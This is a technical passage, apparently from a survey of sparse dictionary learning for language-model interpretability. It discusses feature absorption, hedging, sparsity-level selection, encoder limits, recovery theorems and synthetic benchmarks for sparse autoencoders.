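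Every support that contains c also contains p. This violates the singleton intersection property, so Garfinkle and Hillar's theorem doesn't guarantee that c can be recovered. All the recordings lie along two lines, one through p and one through p + c, so {p, (p + c)/√2} is the only pair of atoms that reconstructs each recording with a single active atom. Independent fits could agree perfectly on this pair even though it is the wrong dictionary.

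Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, named this problem feature absorption and showed that a fit can reach it gradually. In their construction, the encoder detects p with the direction p − δc, and the second atom points along c + δp. As δ rises from 0 to 1, the reconstruction stays perfect and the L1 penalty falls steadily, so no barrier stops gradient descent from moving towards full absorption. Their proof lets the second atom grow longer as δ rises, which exaggerates the drop in the penalty. But with the atom's length fixed at 1, the penalty on inputs with both features still falls, from 2 to 1.41.

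This solution needs an encoder direction that differs from the atom. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* used the same weights for both. An encoder with tied weights can't turn the p latent off when c appears, because p's inner product with p + c is the same as with p alone. Tying the weights therefore rules out this form of absorption, but it reduced performance on MLP activity.

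In Chanin and colleagues' simulations, an L1 SAE with four latents recovered four independent features perfectly. When one feature occurred only alongside a more general one, the SAE absorbed the general feature into the specific feature's latent. The two unrelated features were unaffected.

Absorption can also be partial. When the strength of the general feature varied, its latent had a coefficient of 0.22 instead of 1 if the specific feature was also present, and it turned off entirely when the general feature's strength fell to 0.75. Absorption can also happen when the specific feature sometimes appears without the general one. When the specific feature appeared alone 5% of the time, the general latent still dropped to 0.67 whenever both features were present.

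### Absorption in language models

To look for absorption in real models, Chanin and colleagues used a property with known labels, the first letter of a word. They gave Gemma-2-2B prompts that asked for a word's first letter and recorded the model's activity at that word. They trained linear probes on this activity, which are classifiers that learn a direction from labeled examples. They then compared the probes with latents from Gemma Scope, a set of SAEs released by Google DeepMind, and found that no SAE's latents matched the probes.

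One latent in layer 3 seemed to detect words starting with S, with an F1 score of 0.81. But it was off for "short", a word the model can spell, and another latent that was active on variants of "short" was on instead. The second latent's atom had a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe for S, about a fifth of the main latent's. This latent activated about five times as strongly, though, so it contributed a similar amount of the S direction.

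Setting this latent to zero reduced the model's preference for the correct letter far more than removing any other latent did. When Chanin and colleagues removed the probe's direction from the latent's atom and repeated the test, the effect disappeared. This is good evidence that the model was using the S direction on "short" and that the S latent missed it.

They counted a token as absorbed if the probe correctly identified its first letter, none of the main latents for that letter was active, and one other latent had by far the largest effect on the answer. That latent's atom also had to point at least slightly along the probe's direction. They found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and it was more common in wider and sparser SAEs. The measure probably underestimates absorption, since it misses partial absorption and absorption where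 several latents share the general feature. It also doesn't work after layer 17, because by then the model has moved the letter information to a later token.

*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) disputes the usual account, in which a specific latent absorbs a more general one that contains it. None of the absorbing latents it examined lay inside the corresponding letter latent, and for 99.99% of them, neither latent contained the other. But if this compares the inputs on which the latents are active, the result is unsurprising. An absorbing latent is by definition active on some inputs where the letter latent is off, so it can't lie inside the letter latent, even if the underlying features form a hierarchy.

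Two of the paper's other findings matter more in practice. First, each absorbing latent accounted for only about 1% of the tokens that the letter latent missed, so finding one of them isn't enough to repair the letter latent. Second, not every miss is absorption. Of the 84 Indonesian verbs with the prefix *ber-* that the probe classified correctly but the letter latent missed, only one was a case of absorption. The paper attributes this to the model weakly encoding the first letter of these words.

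### Matryoshka SAEs

Matryoshka SAEs counter absorption by changing the objective. They arrange the latents in nested groups, such as the first 1,000, the first 4,000 and all 16,000, and require each group to reconstruct the activity by itself. The loss is

Σₘ ( ‖y − ŷₘ‖² + λSₘ ),

where ŷₘ is the reconstruction from the first m latents and Sₘ is their sparsity penalty. (The TopK and BatchTopK versions have no penalty term.)

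In the example with p and c, suppose the first group contains only the first atom and the second group contains both. When both features are present, the true code still uses p, so the first group leaves a squared error of 1. The absorbing code turns p off, so the first group reconstructs nothing and the squared error is 2. With λ = 0.2 and an L1 penalty, the loss per input is 0.76 for the true dictionary and 0.96 for the absorbing one. With the ordinary L1 loss, the absorbing dictionary has the lower loss, 0.22 against 0.26 for the true one.

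Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, compared several SAEs on artificial data with known features. Matryoshka SAEs recovered the features best, despite poor reconstruction.

| Method | Rule | Advantage | Distortion |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | Charges for the size of coefficients | Easy to minimize with a fixed dictionary | Shrinkage and absorption |
| L0 | Charges for each active atom | No shrinkage | Absorption; exact fit intractable |
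| TopK | Keeps the k largest values per recording | Exact control of sparsity | Same number of latents for simple and complex inputs |
| BatchTopK | Keeps k values per recording on average | Number of latents can vary | One threshold for all latents after training |
| JumpReLU | Learned threshold for each latent | Thresholds suit individual latents | Drops weak activity |
| Matryoshka | Nested groups each reconstruct the activity | Protects general features | Worse reconstruction; small groups mix features |

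### Dictionaries that are too small

The smallest Matryoshka group in the example has one atom for two features, and p is not the best choice for that atom. With no sparsity penalty, p leaves an average squared error of 0.30 per input, while an atom tilted about 20 degrees from p towards c leaves 0.19. The tilted atom adds a small error when p is alone, but reduces the error by more when c is present.

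If an SAE has fewer latents than there are features, and the features are correlated, it mixes parts of correlated features into the same latent. Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025) call this hedging in *Feature Hedging*. The problem is worse in narrower SAEs. Hedging comes from the reconstruction loss, not from the sparsity penalty that causes absorption, so weakening the penalty wouldn't remove it.

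They consider both conditions almost certainly true of SAEs for language models. If so, the choice of size is a tradeoff, because widening an SAE reduces hedging but, in the first-letter tests, increased absorption. They propose a modified Matryoshka SAE as a remedy.

### The wrong sparsity level

Allowing too few active latents causes similar mixing, even if the dictionary is large enough. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) demonstrated this with five features at right angles, two of them active on average. One feature tended to occur with each of the other four. A BatchTopK SAE with an average of two active latents learned all five features perfectly.

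They then started an SAE at the correct solution but allowed only 1.8 active latents on average. Training moved it away from that solution, and the latents for the other four features each took on a component of the correlated feature. When they made the correlation negative, the added components were negative too. In a language model, a latent for French poetry could include a negative component of a Harry Potter feature because the two rarely appear together.

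A larger test used 50 features, with 11 active on average. An SAE with 11 active latents recovered the features, while SAEs with 5 or 18 did not. The errors affected every latent in the SAE with 5, but many latents were still correct in the one with 18. The SAE with 5 active latents had a reconstruction error of 2.73, lower than the 4.88 of the true dictionary limited to the same number. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also prove that when an SAE has fewer active latents than the data has active features, the correct dictionary is not even a local minimum of the reconstruction error, so a better starting point for training would not help.

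This undermines a standard way of comparing SAEs, in which researchers plot reconstruction error against the number of active latents and prefer the SAE with the lower error. The plot could lead them to reject a method that found the true features.

The order in which one tries sparsity levels also matters. Lowering the number of active latents from 20 to 11 during training still led to the correct features, but raising it from 2 to 11 did not, so it seems safer to start with too many. The setting mattered less for JumpReLU SAEs, since a wide range of penalty strengths led to about 11 active latents.

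Zhang (2026), in *HiPACE*, calculates how strong an L0 penalty must be before a single general atom replaces several specific ones. Suppose k related features are active together, and each differs from their shared direction by a residual of size α. Separate atoms reconstruct the recording exactly and cost kλ. The shared atom costs only λ but leaves a squared error of kα². It is cheaper when λ exceeds

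α²k/(k − 1).

For three features with α = 0.5, the threshold is 0.375. Zhang also calls this absorption, but here the specific features disappear, whereas in Chanin and colleagues' cases the general feature fails to fire on some inputs where it should. In SAEs for Pythia-160m, the gap between general and specific atoms followed the ordering the formula predicts, with partial correlations of −0.68 at layer 6 and −0.93 at layer 11. These correlations support the predicted ordering but not the exact threshold.

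### Splitting in larger dictionaries

When researchers enlarge a dictionary, general latents often split into more specific ones. A latent for mathematics may be replaced by separate latents for algebra and geometry. In a layer 0 SAE, Chanin and colleagues found one latent for tokens starting with a lowercase L and another for tokens starting with an uppercase L. They detected splitting by training classifiers on a growing number of latents and checking whether an additional latent raised the F1 score by more than 0.03. Splitting was more common in sparser SAEs.

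Splitting is less of a problem than absorption, because someone who wants a detector for the letter L can combine the two latents. But an absorbed feature is scattered over many latents whose labels don't include it.

With an L1 penalty, there is no reason to expect splitting to stop once the dictionary has an atom for every true feature. An extra atom pointing directly at a recording lowers the L1 norm of that recording's coefficients, as it did for the earlier recording (1, 1). Dorrell shows that, as a result, some optimal dictionary with enough atoms reconstructs each recording with just one. Two features whose strengths vary independently produce recordings in every direction between them, so the number of atoms for them can keep growing until there is one for each recording.

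This process has limits, because recordings that lie along the same ray from the decoder's constant vector can share an atom, and recordings close enough to that vector need none. In one test, Dorrell fitted up to 30 atoms to points arranged in a cross, and the fit used only four, one for each arm. If the number of atoms used levels off as the dictionary grows, it may therefore reflect the number of distinct directions in the recordings, which can be much larger than the number of features.

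### What an optimal dictionary must look like

In 2010, Rémi Gribonval and Karin Schnass derived conditions that any locally optimal dictionary must meet. Unlike the uniqueness theorems, their approach assumes nothing about how the data arose. Their result covers dictionaries with as many atoms as dimensions. Dorrell derives similar conditions for dictionaries of any size, with non-negative codes and an L1 penalty.

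The method is to change one atom's coefficients slightly across all the recordings, keeping them non-negative, and calculate the effect on the loss. If any such change lowers the loss, the dictionary isn't optimal. Ruling out changes that are combinations of the existing codes gives the earlier condition for two atoms at an angle θ, that −cos θ must lie within the second coefficient's normalized range when the first is zero.

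We can apply this to p and c, assuming p is present in half of all recordings. In the true dictionary, c is always off when p is off, so its normalized range is the single value −1. Since p and c are at right angles, −cos θ is 0, which is outside that range, and the condition fails. In the absorbing dictionary, the atoms are 45 degrees apart, so −cos θ is −0.71. The second atom ranges from −1 to 5.7 while the first is off, and the first ranges from −1 to 1.9 while the second is off. Both ranges include −0.71, so the absorbing dictionary passes.

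With more than two atoms, all of an atom's cosines must satisfy the condition together. The list of negated cosines must be a weighted average of the normalized codes that occur while the atom is off. Mutually exclusive categories, such as "mammal" and "fish", satisfy this at right angles as long as some recordings contain none of them, and at any angles if at least half the recordings contain none of them. Splitting and absorption both replace a hierarchy with exclusive categories, which explains why fits favor them. Dorrell describes absorption as splitting in which one of the categories is "none of the others".

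Another condition applies to the features the dictionary omits. An optimal dictionary can omit a feature that varies widely while each atom is off. But if it has an atom for "dog" and none for "labrador", the "dog" atom must include some of the labrador direction, however different the two directions are. The same mixing occurred in the one-atom example, where the best atom tilted from p towards c.

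The theory also accounts for the pairs of opposite atoms mentioned earlier. Other researchers found such pairs in SAEs for Gemma 2, among latents active on 10 to 50% of inputs. For a single variable and a weak penalty, the best constant vector is at the median. If the variable is at its minimum more than half the time, the median equals the minimum and one atom is enough. Otherwise, values lie on both sides of the median, and the dictionary needs two opposite atoms.

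Dorrell checked the pairwise condition on about 3,700 latents of an SAE for GPT-2, or 14 million pairs, and found no violations on the type of text used for training or on English Wikipedia. Some pairs did violate it on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code. On French text, for example, a latent for French loan words was active whenever a certain grammatical latent was.

This gives researchers a cheap way to check whether an existing dictionary suits new data. Passing is necessary but not sufficient for optimality.

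### Ways to choose

Researchers who have labels for some features can choose the settings whose latents best predict those labels. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did this with more than 100 classification tasks on Gemma-2-2b and Llama-3.2-1b, using SAEs with 32,768 latents. Performance peaked at about 200 active latents, whereas many public SAEs have fewer than 100 active. But in the earlier first-letter tests, Gemma Scope latents were cleanest with 25 to 100 active, depending on the layer. This suggests that the best number of active latents depends on which features are tested, although the SAEs also differed in other ways. Choosing settings by labels assumes that the labeled features are typical of the rest.

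When there are no labels, the sparsity level can be judged by how much the atoms overlap. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso average the absolute cosine similarity over all pairs of atoms, because mixing the same features into many latents should make the latents more alike. In their simulations, the average was lowest at the true sparsity level. In the language models, it rose sharply below about 200 active latents, which was also where classification performance peaked. But one of the Gemma curves was nearly flat over a wide range above that point, and they recommend the measure mainly for ruling out levels that are clearly too low. Using it also means assuming that the true directions overlap little, which may not hold for related features.

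A single level may not suit every latent. Some latents seemed to mix features less in a Gemma SAE with 750 active latents than in an SAE with 200, and others more. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that the level was too low for some latents and too high for others. This would favor JumpReLU, which sets a separate threshold for each latent.

Another option is to choose the dictionary size at which independent fits agree best, as Arora and colleagues did for word embeddings. This assumes that wrong dictionaries differ from run to run, but every run can produce the same feature absorption.

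One can also treat the choice as a data compression problem and pick the settings that minimize description length, the total number of bits needed to transmit the dictionary, the codes and the reconstruction error. Adding atoms makes the dictionary longer but can make the codes shorter, so in principle this method could balance dictionary size, sparsity and error without a separate λ. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey applied it to SAEs in 2024. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso object that the 2024 version can't choose a sparsity level for a given width, because it requires all the SAEs being compared to reconstruct about equally well.

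The result also depends on how we turn the codes into bits. Suppose p is present in 10% of recordings, and c in 30% of those. If we encode each latent separately, specifying which latents are active takes 0.66 bits per recording with the true dictionary and 0.56 with the absorbing one. If we instead encode c only when p is present, the true dictionary also takes 0.56 bits. The absorbing dictionary therefore has an advantage only when the encoding ignores the hierarchy. To choose the encoding, we already need some idea of how the system's features are related.

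## Fitting the dictionary and inferring the codes

A penalty and a dictionary size determine which dictionary scores best, but no known algorithm finds it efficiently for every data set. The resulting atoms can therefore depend on the algorithm and its starting point.

### The two-step loop

Classical dictionary learning alternates between inferring codes and adjusting atoms, as Olshausen and Field did with their image patches. Later methods differ mainly in how they carry out these two steps.

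Matching pursuit infers a code greedily. It picks the atom with the largest inner product with the recording (ignoring sign), subtracts that atom's contribution, and repeats on the remainder. Orthogonal matching pursuit also refits all the chosen coefficients after each pick. Both are fast, but an early mistake can use up one of the k atoms allowed. Suppose the atoms are (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0.6, 0.6, 0.53), and the recording is (1, 1, 0), the sum of the first two. The recording's inner product is 1 with each of the first two atoms but 1.2 with the third, so both methods pick the third first. With k = 2, they then can't reach the correct code, which is the only exact one.

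Iterative soft thresholding (ISTA) minimizes the L1 objective in many small steps. Each step changes the code to reduce the reconstruction loss, then moves every coefficient towards zero by a fixed amount, stopping at zero. For the earlier atoms d₁ = (1, 0), d₂ = (0, 1) and d₃ = (0.8, 0.6), with λ = 0.2, a suitable step is

a ← shrink( a + ½Dᵀ(y − Da), 0.05 ).

Suppose the recording is 2d₃ = (1.6, 1.2) and the code starts at all zeros. The first step gives (0.75, 0.55, 0.95), with all three atoms active. Later steps slowly replace d₁ and d₂ with d₃. After roughly 100 steps, the coefficients of d₁ and d₂ have reached zero, and the code settles at (0, 0, 1.9). L1 shrinkage reduces the last coefficient from 2 to 1.9.

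After each round of inferring the codes, K-SVD updates the dictionary one atom at a time. It takes the recordings that use the atom, subtracts what the other atoms contribute, and finds the direction that best fits the remainders, updating the atom's coefficients at the same time. Suppose the remainders are (2, 1) and (1, 2) and the atom is currently (1, 0). The best direction is (0.71, 0.71), which has a coefficient of 2.12 on each recording and reduces the total squared error from 5 to 1.

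If neither step ever raises the objective, the loop eventually stops making progress. It may stop at the wrong dictionary.

### Why the loop can get stuck

In a convex problem, every local minimum is a global one. Inferring L1 codes for fixed atoms is convex, and so is fitting atoms to fixed codes if the atoms can have any length up to 1. The joint problem isn't convex, because the model multiplies two unknowns. For example, if the recording is the single number 1 and the model has one atom d and one coefficient a, both d = a = 1 and d = a = −1 reconstruct it perfectly, but the point halfway between them, d = a = 0, gives a reconstruction of 0. In larger dictionaries, reordering the atoms and their coefficients together gives an equally good solution, but the average of the two solutions is usually a bad one.

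Dorrell shows that the L1 problem with non-negative codes can be rewritten as a convex one if the dictionary is wide enough. For N recordings, N(N + 1)/2 atoms suffice, which is 500,500 atoms for 1,000 recordings. Checking whether a candidate solution satisfies the convex problem's constraints is still NP-hard, so the result is more useful for theory than for fitting.

### Algorithms with a guarantee

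Spielman, Wang and Wright (2012), in *Exact Recovery of Sparsely-Used Dictionaries*, gave what they believed was the first efficient algorithm proven to recover the true dictionary. It avoids the two-step loop. If each atom is active in 10% of recordings, independently of the others, then a list of one atom's coefficients across all recordings has 10% non-zero entries, while the sum of two such lists has about 19%. The sparsest lists are therefore the unmixed ones.

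If the dictionary is square and invertible, each of these lists is a weighted sum of the individual neurons' activity, so the algorithm can search for the weights without knowing the dictionary. It solves a convex problem, minimizing the L1 norm of the weighted sum under a linear constraint that rules out the answer zero. It repeats this with many constraints, each built from one or two of the recordings, and keeps the n sparsest linearly independent lists. It then computes the dictionary from these lists.

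The guarantee covers noiseless recordings with randomly chosen supports and random coefficients that are equally likely to be positive or negative. The atoms may overlap to any degree, but on average at most about √n of them can be active in each recording. The number of recordings must grow as n² log² n, which for 512 neurons is about 10 million times an unspecified constant. Spielman and colleagues also show that, under this model, the number of recordings needed to make the dictionary unique is only proportional to n log n, far fewer than the uniqueness theorems discussed earlier require.

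The sparsity limit is close to the best possible for this approach, which fails once the number of active atoms reaches the order of √(n log n). A more serious restriction for language models is that a square dictionary has only as many atoms as dimensions, so it cannot represent features in superposition.

In 2015, Sanjeev Arora, Rong Ge, Tengyu Ma and Ankur Moitra proved that simple versions of the two-step loop converge to the true dictionary, even when it is overcomplete, if they start close to it. They also gave a procedure for finding such a starting point. Their theorem requires atoms with low coherence and, apart from logarithmic factors, at most about √n active atoms, where n is the dimension of the data. For Llama 3.1 8B, n is 4,096 and √n is 64. The SAEs described earlier for that model have 64 to 256 active latents, which is at or above this limit, although the theorem's unspecified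 constants prevent an exact comparison. The theorem also assumes that the active atoms are chosen at random, whereas features of language depend on one another.

### One pass instead of a search

The first ISTA step in the example above has the form of an SAE encoder. It multiplies the recording by a fixed matrix and subtracts a threshold, and if codes must be non-negative, it sets negative results to zero. An SAE learns the matrix and the thresholds from data and stops after this one step. Encoding therefore takes little computation, but in the example one step left all three atoms active.

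Better weights can't always fix this. Suppose that every recording is a positive multiple of d₁, d₂ or d₃, and we want a ReLU latent that is on for d₃ and off for the other two. Let w be its encoder weights, with no threshold. To be off for d₁ and d₂, it needs w · d₁ ≤ 0 and w · d₂ ≤ 0. But d₃ = 0.8d₁ + 0.6d₂, so

w · d₃ = 0.8(w · d₁) + 0.6(w · d₂) ≤ 0,

and the latent is off for d₃ as well.

A threshold t helps if the coefficients don't vary much. The latent is off for the largest multiples of d₁ and d₂ only if w · d₁ and w · d₂ are at most t/c_max, where c_max is the largest coefficient. Then w · d₃ is at most 1.4t/c_max. The latent is on for the smallest multiple of d₃ only if w · d₃ is greater than t/c_min, where c_min is the smallest coefficient. Both conditions can hold only if c_max is less than 1.4 times c_min.

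The weights (1, 1) with a threshold of 1.2 work for coefficients between 1 and 1.2, but no weights and threshold work for coefficients between 1 and 2. Even in the narrower range, ReLU subtracts the threshold, so the latent's output rises from 0.2 to 0.48 while the true coefficient rises only from 1 to 1.2. JumpReLU can output the correct value, but has the same limit on the range of coefficients.

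A search has no such limit, and with one active atom it only has to compare inner products. The inner products of 2d₃ with the three atoms are 1.6, 1.2 and 2, so the largest correctly identifies the third atom. This always works for a single active atom when all atoms have length 1, because a positive multiple of an atom has its largest inner product with that atom. A TopK encoder with k = 1 does this in one pass if its weights equal the atoms, so the difficulty here comes from switching each latent on or off separately. With two active atoms, comparing inner products can fail too. On the recording (1, 1, 0) from the matching pursuit example, a TopK encoder with k = 2 and these weights would also wrongly keep the third atom.

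### The amortization gap

O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024), in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*, studied the difference between the codes an SAE encoder can produce and the best codes a search could find. Statisticians call this an amortization gap, because the encoder replaces a separate search for each recording with one function learned in advance. The paper considers N features stored in fewer than N dimensions, with up to K active, where K is at least 2. It assumes the restricted isometry property, so a search could recover the codes, and they proved that a linear map followed by ReLU can't recover all of them.

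The proof starts with the case where only feature 1 is active. Latent 1 must then output the feature's strength, and the inputs to all the other latents' ReLUs must be zero or negative. The same holds for feature 2 and latent 2. When both features are active, the inputs to the ReLUs add up because the map is linear, so latent 1 receives the strength of feature 1 plus feature 2's contribution. Its output is right only if that contribution is exactly zero. Repeating this for every pair shows that each feature must affect only its own latent. The map from features to latents would then have N independent outputs, which is impossible because everything passes through only M dimensions.

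The proof leaves out the encoder's bias. Adding one doesn't help if strengths can vary freely, because a ReLU latent then needs a bias of zero to output the correct strength every time.

The theorem rules out perfect recovery of every sparse code, but it doesn't establish how large the errors are on typical inputs. O'Neill and colleagues explain that it is compatible with earlier positive results for ReLU autoencoders. Those results assume random codes and weights that start near the true dictionary, and they guarantee only approximate recovery or recovery with high probability. The theorem also doesn't apply to encoders with several layers or steps, including the multistep encoders that Nelson and colleagues use in their identifiable SAE.

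To measure the gap, O'Neill and colleagues generated data from 16 known features in 8 dimensions, with three active at a time. They compared four encoders:

- the usual SAE encoder;
- an MLP, which has at least one additional hidden layer;
- sparse coding, which searches for each code by gradient descent on the L1 objective;
- a hybrid that trains an SAE and then replaces its encoder with a search.

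They scored each one by the average correlation between the true features and their matched latents. When the encoders trained on the true codes, the widest MLP scored about 0.1 higher than the SAE encoder. When the encoders had the true dictionary but not the codes, the MLPs scored nearly 10% higher than the SAE, and the hybrid scored highest.

When both the dictionary and the codes were unknown, as they are in practice, sparse coding scored over 10% higher on the codes than the other three methods. Sparse coding and the MLP also recovered the atoms about 10% better than the SAE did. A weak encoder can therefore damage the dictionary as well as the codes, probably because training adjusts the atoms to compensate for the encoder's mistakes. O'Neill and colleagues tried 1,000 features in 200 dimensions only with known codes, and the MLP's advantage was slightly larger there.

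Engels and colleagues gained little from using a stronger encoding procedure while keeping the dictionary fixed. This may be because the dictionary had already adapted to the weak encoder, so their test may underestimate what training with a better encoder would achieve.

O'Neill and colleagues trained with different encoders on GPT-2, fitting 16,896 atoms to 768-dimensional activity from layer 9. Their search method took 100 gradient steps per batch. They scored interpretability much as Cunningham and colleagues had, using GPT-4o to describe each latent from its ten strongest activations.

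| Encoder | Normalized squared error | Active latents | Dead latents | Median interpretability (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE | 0.061 | 35.7 | 11% | about 0.6 |
| MLP | 0.055 | 31.1 | 22% | 0.83 |
| Search | 0.070 | 18.6 | none | about 0.6 |

The MLP reconstructed the activity better than the SAE and used fewer active latents. The search had the largest error but used about half as many latents as the SAE, so the table doesn't show whether the search or the SAE is better at equal sparsity. The search's codes had no exact zeros, and its count of 18.6 active latents ignores coefficients below 0.00001. O'Neill and colleagues also say they hadn't optimized the search for data of this size.

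The better encoders need more computation to run. By O'Neill and colleagues' formulas for counting arithmetic operations, the MLP needs about 6 times as many per input as the SAE at these sizes, and a search with 100 steps needs about 100 times as many. The gap was smaller in the artificial tests when they included training, and sparse coding reached its higher score with about as much computation as a medium-sized MLP.

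O'Neill and colleagues think Bricken and colleagues' preference for a weak encoder is too restrictive, because a transformer's activity comes from many rounds of computation. Their MLP result is good evidence that a stronger encoder needn't make latents harder to interpret, but it doesn't address Bricken and colleagues' worry that the network itself can't read those latents.

### What theory says about SAEs

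Even if no encoder is perfect, an SAE might recover the true features when few of them are active. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (Cui, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proves that as each feature's chance of being active approaches zero, the SAE with the lowest reconstruction loss recovers all the features. The proof is for a simple SAE that has no bias or L1 penalty and uses the same weights for encoding and decoding. It assumes that the features are independent and that no two feature directions have a positive inner product.

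Nearly every recording contains at most one feature. If no two atoms have a positive inner product, the latents for the other features then receive zero or negative inputs, and ReLU sets them to zero. The atoms d₁, d₂ and d₃ don't meet this condition because d₃ has positive inner products with the other two. Three directions in a plane at 120 degrees to one another meet it, since each pair has an inner product of −0.5.

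Cui and colleagues use those three directions to show how SAEs fail when more features are active. With strengths of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.3, the SAE's code is (0.3, 0, 0). They conclude that SAEs generally fail to recover the true features unless these are extremely sparse. But the example combines two problems, and only the second is due to the encoder. First, equal amounts of the three directions cancel, so strengths of 0.4, 0.2 and 0 produce exactly the same recording, and no method could determine which strengths were the original ones. Second, a search could still find (0.4, 0.2, 0), which reconstructs the recording perfectly, but the SAE produces a code that does not.

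The condition on the directions is also very restrictive, because at most 2n directions in n dimensions can have pairwise inner products of zero or less. The theorem therefore can't cover a layer with 512 dimensions and 4,096 features. It also doesn't cover Cui and colleagues' simulations, which had 200 features in 20 dimensions, unless most of the features had no direction. Their SAEs did mix fewer features per latent as the features became sparser, which fits the general idea.

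They propose giving some coordinates of the activity vector more weight in the reconstruction loss, using each coordinate's variance as a sign of how few features it mixes. On Pythia-160M, this raised an automatic interpretability score by an average of 3.8 percentage points across 12 layers. The improvement is useful if it replicates elsewhere, but it doesn't show that the SAEs recovered more true features. Weighting individual coordinates also assumes that they mean something, which is doubtful in layers where the coordinate system is arbitrary.

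Dorrell describes a related result by Tang and colleagues (2025), who study an approximation to the loss that holds when features are sparse enough. Only the true features minimize this approximation.

### A training procedure with a guarantee

Theorems about the best SAE don't show that training will find it. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (Chen, Sheen and colleagues, 2025) proves that one training procedure recovers the true features of suitable data. The procedure adjusts each latent's bias to control how often that latent is active, and its loss has no sparsity penalty.

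The data must be exact sums of a small, bounded number of features with non-negative coefficients. The features need random directions, similar frequencies and coefficients that are often large enough to notice. They must also rarely occur together. With n features, the share of inputs containing one feature that also contain a given second feature must be far below 1/√n, which is about 1.6% for 4,096 features.

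This last condition excludes hierarchies, and probably many ordinary correlations in language. For example, every input with "labrador" also has "dog". In Chen and colleagues' simulations, the share of features recovered fell sharply as co-occurrence approached 1/√n, so the condition matters for recovery and not just for the proof.

Under these assumptions, after a fixed number of training steps every feature has its own latent, with a cosine similarity close to 1. The proof simplifies training by keeping the bias fixed and making the SAE's output so small that the latents don't affect one another. It therefore needs an enormous number of latents, at least about

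n · (1/p)^(1/h²),

where p is the share of inputs on which a latent is active. The number h is roughly the highest strength that a feature still reaches on a reasonable share of its inputs, when each code has length 1. With three equally strong features per input, h² is 1/3. If p is 1%, the formula gives a million latents per feature. With 40 equally strong features it would give 10⁸⁰.

In simulations, up to three latents per feature were enough. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference to interaction between latents. In ordinary training, once one latent has learned a feature, the reconstruction includes it and it disappears from the error. The error then does little to push other latents toward the same feature. The theorem leaves out this effect, so it doesn't explain why SAEs of ordinary size work when they do.

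Chen and colleagues also trained a fuller version of the procedure on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters. With about 66,000 latents, it balanced sparsity and reconstruction about as well as TopK and better than L1. This result can't confirm that the procedure recovered the model's features, because the true features of a language model aren't known.

### Starting points and dead latents

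The proof requires so many latents because each feature must start with at least one latent pointing slightly towards it, and random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular to any given feature. Adding random latents is a very inefficient way to improve this initial alignment. In 512 dimensions, the proof's formula gives a starting cosine similarity of about 0.07 with three latents per feature, and only about 0.23 with a million.

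A latent can also stop learning altogether. If a ReLU latent is off on every input, small changes to its weights don't affect the loss, so gradient descent doesn't update it. In O'Neill and colleagues' GPT-2 experiment, the dead latents in the table amount to about 1,900 of the SAE's atoms and 3,700 of the MLP's. Training had used a common remedy, giving dead latents new random directions every 15,000 steps, but these latents were still dead. A dictionary with many dead latents is effectively smaller than its stated size, which makes hedging more likely.

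To try to prevent this, Chen and colleagues check every 50 steps how often each latent is active. If a latent is active more often than its target, they lower its bias by a fraction of the latent's highest recent input. If it is active on fewer than one input in a million, they raise its bias, using the average of the highest inputs to latents with the same target. The bias always stays between −1 and 0.

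The target also affects which features a latent learns. According to the theory, a latent suits a feature present in a fraction f of inputs if its target is between f and roughly √f. For a feature that occurs once in 10,000 inputs, the target should be between 0.01% and about 1%. The version for language models therefore divides the latents into ten groups, with targets from 10% down to 0.1%.

Chen and colleagues tested the groups on artificial data in which half the features were rarer than the rest. With a single target, recovery of the rare features dropped significantly once they occurred less than 30% as often as the common ones. With groups, the SAE still recovered a good part of the rare features when they occurred less than 10% as often. When half the features had smaller coefficients instead of lower frequencies, the groups gave no clear advantage.

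## Testing against known answers and random controls

A language model's true features are unknown, so researchers test SAEs on systems whose features are known and count how many the SAEs find. If a method misses known features, there is less reason to trust the ones it finds elsewhere. Researchers also compare SAEs with random controls, in which either the network has random weights or part of the SAE stays fixed at random values. When a control scores the same as a real fit, the score is poor evidence that the fit recovered the network's features.

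### A test with 3,200 known features

In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated activity vectors of 100 numbers from 3,200 features with random directions, or 32 features per dimension. Each feature was active independently of the others, with an average of 20 active at a time. Earlier artificial tests typically used dictionaries about twice as large as the number of dimensions, whereas SAEs for language models often have at least 32 times as many latents as dimensions.

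Each SAE had the correct number of latents and the correct average number of active ones. A feature counted as recovered if some atom had a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with it. All features were equally frequent in one version of the test, while in the other their frequencies ranged from about 1 in 300,000 to 6%, because in real SAEs a few latents are active often and most are rarely active.

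| SAE | Recovered, equal frequencies | Recovered, long-tailed frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| TopK | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK | 3 of 3,200 | 9% |
| JumpReLU | 3 of 3,200 | 7% |

The BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs still explained 67% of the variance with equal frequencies and 71% with long-tailed ones. An SAE can therefore reconstruct activity fairly well while having almost none of the right atoms.

The abstract of the February 2026 version reports only the 9%, as a result about SAEs in general. The TopK results are in an appendix, and they change the conclusion considerably. TopK minimizes the same reconstruction error as BatchTopK, with the same average number of active latents, yet it recovered nearly every feature when frequencies were equal. BatchTopK's failure therefore probably has more to do with how training proceeds under its selection rule than with the reconstruction objective. Korznikov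 and colleagues suggest that the objective is at fault, since it rewards any sparse code that rebuilds the input, but they also call TopK's success surprising and speculate that its simpler rule is more stable.

The 9% figure also gives a feature that occurs once in 300,000 inputs the same weight as one that occurs in 6% of them. The recovered features were almost exclusively the most frequent. With this distribution of frequencies, the most frequent 9% of features account for about 60% of all feature occurrences, and the most frequent 43% account for nearly 99%. So TopK missed more than half of the features but very little of the total activity. Someone who wants a summary of the activity would lose little, but someone looking for a rare and dangerous behavior might lose the feature they need.

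### How hard is the test?

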